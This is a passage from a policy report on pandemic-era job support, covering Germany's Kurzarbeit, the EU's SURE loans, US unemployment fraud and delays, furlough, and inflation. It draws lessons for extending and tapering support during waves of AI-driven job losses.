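Germany already had a short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, so the government could change the rules instead of building a programme. It made access easier, raised payments for people who stayed on short hours for months, and extended the special terms several times. At its peak in April 2020, the scheme covered about 6 million workers, nearly a fifth of employees. Unemployment rose only from about 5 percent to 6.4 percent.

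Kurzarbeit also shows that a reserve can pay for the first wave of support without a dispute over funding, but may not last through later ones. Germany's employment agency entered 2020 with almost €26 billion saved from payroll contributions. Over the next two years, it spent about €42 billion on short-time work, used up its savings, and needed roughly €24 billion from the federal budget. The federal government could cover the later waves because it had excellent credit. Germany eased access to the scheme again during the energy crisis of 2022, before the agency had time to rebuild its savings.

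Other European countries faced higher borrowing costs. Through a programme called SURE, the European Commission borrowed on behalf of all EU members and lent the money for short-time work and similar schemes. It lent €98.4 billion to 19 countries, and almost half went to Italy and Spain. The Commission estimated that the programme saved the 19 countries about €9 billion in interest, because lenders charged the EU less than they would have charged those countries.

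EU governments agreed in May 2020 to create SURE, a scheme that lent them money to protect jobs. It could not lend until all of them had signed guarantees, so the first money arrived in late October, too late for the first wave of the pandemic but in time for the second. Because SURE made loans rather than grants, it lowered countries' borrowing costs, but they still had to repay the money. It closed at the end of 2022, so the EU would need a new agreement to use it for AI job losses.

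### Late payments and fraud

Emergency programmes are slow when the government has to build them during the emergency. PUA made its first payment 38 days after the law was signed, and the typical first cheque contained six or seven weeks of arrears. American states had paid only 47 percent of that year's initial unemployment insurance claims by the end of April 2020 and 56 percent by the end of August, though some of the unpaid claims were ineligible. In a study cited by Ganong and colleagues, people who waited a month longer for their money cut their spending by 10 percentage points more than people who waited less than a month.

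Long-running support also failed when people had to move between programmes. In the spring of 2021, many Americans reached the end of their benefit year and had to file a new claim to keep receiving payments. Large numbers then dropped off the rolls, which suggests that the paperwork stopped payments to many people who were still eligible. Any government supporting people through a second wave would face the same problem, because first-wave claims would be expiring just as new ones arrived.

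States sped up payments by relaxing their checks, and criminals took advantage. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. The Labor Department thinks this is too high. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) seems to have been the most vulnerable program because applicants could at first declare that they qualified without proof. AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* makes a rough guess that 15 to 26 percent of PUA payments were fraudulent.

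Britain lost less on furlough because the tax authority already had employers' payroll records. The National Audit Office reports an estimate that employers wrongly claimed £2.3 billion, about 3 percent of the total, for people who were still working. This estimate covers only one kind of abuse, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figure. The British approach also left people out. An earlier report from the same office found that up to 2.9 million people were ineligible for the main schemes, including many who had recently become self-employed. Grants to the self-employed did not depend on how much income they had lost, so recipients' average profits, including the grants, rose by £2,217 in the first year.

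Speed and accuracy conflict much less when a government already knows what people earn, as few benefit offices do for contractors.

### Debt and inflation

American federal debt held by the public rose from 79 percent of GDP in 2019 to nearly 100 percent a year later, partly because GDP fell. The added debt carried low interest at first. But if a government borrows an extra 20 percent of GDP at 1 percent interest and later refinances at 4 percent, its interest bill rises by 0.6 percent of GDP a year. That is more than twice what the government in the earlier two-wave example put into its reserve each year.

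Inflation was the more visible drawback. American consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, and economists still disagree about how much of this government support caused. In 2022, Òscar Jordà and his colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that its larger payments to households may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. François de Soyres, Ana Maria Santacreu and Henry Young put the effect at about 2.5 points. Mark Zandi of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics attributed almost none of the inflation in May 2022 to the American Rescue Plan.

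Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early surge in inflation. The overheated labour market mattered little at first, but its effect was more persistent. Their model doesn't isolate the effect of government support, so it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is over how much that support raised prices. If households use relief payments to buy cars while factories are short of parts, car prices jump, and an economist could reasonably attribute the increase to either the payments or the shortage.

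The comparison between countries has the opposite weakness, since the effects of other differences in the United States may be mistaken for effects of its spending. Inflation later went above 10 percent in both Britain and the euro area, where energy was a much larger cause than in the United States. Support probably added between a small amount and 3 percentage points to American inflation, and the larger figures are more plausible for 2021 than for 2022.

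Unemployment benefits made up a little under a fifth of the roughly $5 trillion in American relief. If all of that relief added 3 percentage points to inflation, a proportional share for benefits would be about half a point. Their true share could be somewhat higher because unemployed people spend more of each dollar. Still, this suggests that a government could support displaced workers generously with far less inflation than the whole relief effort may have caused.

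### Did early generosity use up later support?

Countries with good credit could still fund further support after the first round of spending. Congress passed $2.8 trillion of further relief within a year of the CARES Act, and the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds stayed below 2 percent throughout 2021. Britain repeatedly extended furlough, then spent tens of billions of pounds on help with energy bills in 2022. But central banks were buying huge amounts of government bonds for much of this time, so low interest rates are weak evidence of what private lenders alone would have accepted.

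Poorer countries could spend less on support from the start, mainly because they entered the pandemic with less room to borrow. According to the IMF, advanced economies had committed nearly 12 percent of GDP in extra spending and tax relief by the autumn of 2021, compared with about 6 percent in emerging economies and about 3 percent in low-income countries.

In September 2022, a new British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Interest rates on 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, and the Bank of England had to intervene. Pandemic debt may have made lenders more nervous, but those same lenders had financed a much larger sum for furlough. They seem to have cared a great deal about whether the borrowing was temporary and backed by a plan.

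The early withdrawals by American states are the clearest case of a political limit. The federal government was paying for the benefits, so a state saved almost nothing by refusing them. Arbogast and Dupor note that all but one of the governors who ended the benefits early were Republicans. Those states had also recovered more of their lost jobs, and their governors said that benefits were keeping people from taking work. The $600 supplement also lapsed in July 2020 because the parties disagreed, when the government could borrow for almost nothing.

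Support for spending also weakened after the rise in inflation, which Reuters attributes mostly to supply shortages. Senator Joe Manchin cited both inflation and the national debt when he blocked the Democrats' next big spending bill in December 2021. But governing parties lost support almost everywhere, however much they had spent. The Financial Times found that in 2024 they lost vote share in every developed country that held a national election. Early spending probably reduced later support somewhat, mainly to the extent that it raised prices, but the size of the effect is unknown.

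The law can also limit how governments pace spending. In November 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing authority to a climate fund. A government that expects several waves of AI job losses would need its parliament to explicitly approve borrowing for all of them, since a court might not let it carry over unused borrowing authority from the first.

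### Why AI job losses would be harder

Most pandemic layoffs were temporary. About 70 percent of the Americans who left unemployment in the second quarter of 2020 went back to their old employer, compared with about 20 percent in normal times. At the normal rate, 80 of every 100 people returning to work would need a new employer, instead of 30. They would take longer to find work, and more of them would need training.

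Furlough would also be much worse value. If AI later eliminated three-quarters of the jobs that a scheme like Britain's protected, the cost of each job that lasted would rise from £17,500 to £70,000.

During the pandemic, governments knew what was causing job losses, had daily infection counts, and often knew when shops would close because they had ordered it. A finance ministry watching AI layoffs would have only the slow and ambiguous figures described earlier, and might mistake a pause between waves for the end. From December 2020 governments also had vaccines, so each time they extended support they could roughly guess when it would no longer be needed. AI disruption would have no comparable event to mark its end.

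AI would also affect different workers. Pandemic layoffs fell mainly on low-paid service workers, and a flat supplement replaced a large share of their lost pay. Someone who earned $500 a week and receives $250 in regular benefits gets 110 percent of her old pay with a $300 supplement. With the same supplement, someone who earned $1,500 and receives a capped benefit of $500 gets only 53 percent. If AI displaces many accountants and programmers, flat payments would leave them far below their former pay, and matching their salaries would cost much more.

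Supporting workers through AI job disruption would be easier in some ways than it was in the pandemic. AI might raise output while it displaces people, so support would be less likely to push up prices than it was when factories and ports were short of workers. Nobody would have to stay at home, so governments could offer job-search help and training from the first week.

### Extending, tapering and ending support

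The pandemic supports several rules for the time between waves, but it tested some of them only under conditions that AI may not reproduce.

| Rule | Evidence for it | What is still a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on an extension at least two months before support ends | Britain's late reversal and the American lapse of July 2020 | The exact notice period |
| Keep basic benefits while jobs are scarce | People in early-ending states lost far more in benefits than they gained in pay | When to stop if the jobs never return |
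| Cut supplements in steps | Spending dropped at once when the $600 ended | The size and timing of the steps |
| Make employers pay a rising share of job subsidies | Britain's withdrawal in 2021, in a strong labour market | The timetable, and when to give up on a job |
| Keep programmes ready between waves | Kurzarbeit expanded quickly, while PUA paid late and lost money to fraud | How much readiness is worth paying for |
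| Approve borrowing for later waves in advance | The German court ruling | How much to approve |

Two months' notice before support ends would cover the 45 days that large British employers need for consultation and the 60 days' warning that American law generally requires before a mass layoff. Automatic triggers can largely determine whether support continues, but somebody still has to tell employers and claimants what will happen. If the figures are unclear two months before the end date, the government should extend support. A mistaken extension costs a few weeks of benefits and can be reversed, while a firm that has dismissed its staff may not take them back.

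Suppose a claimant receives $350 a week in regular benefits and a $300 supplement. Ending the supplement all at once cuts her income by 46 percent. Reducing it by $100 every eight weeks cuts her income in three smaller steps of 15, 18 and 22 percent. If she stays out of work throughout, this costs $2,400 more when the first cut comes on the original end date, and nothing extra when it comes eight weeks earlier. No government tried exactly this during the pandemic, so the case for it is inferred from how people spent.

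Tapering a supplement mainly saves money gradually. People who lost only the $300 weekly supplement in 2021 did not find work noticeably faster, so a ministry shouldn't expect the cuts to reduce the number of claims. If a second wave starts during the taper, the simplest course is to restore the full supplement for both old and new claimants. With the second wave under way, workers from the first would be competing with a new group for the same jobs and would have less chance of replacing the lost income.

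Subsidies for keeping staff need a stricter test. After six months, a government could check how many subsidised workers have returned to their normal hours. If most have, another extension is reasonable. If only a fifth have, the jobs have probably gone, and the money would do more good as benefits, training or wage insurance that workers can take to another employer. Both figures are guesses, and a ministry should revise them once it has data from a first wave.

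When a wave ends, the payments should stop but the programme should remain in law. Whittaker and Isaacs count nine occasions since 1935 on which Congress created temporary unemployment benefits, usually by passing a new law. A permanent version of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), closed to new claims in ordinary years, would let states collect contractors' earnings records and test their fraud checks while few people needed the money. The upkeep would be small next to the $100 billion or more that fraud may have taken from the hurried pandemic payments.
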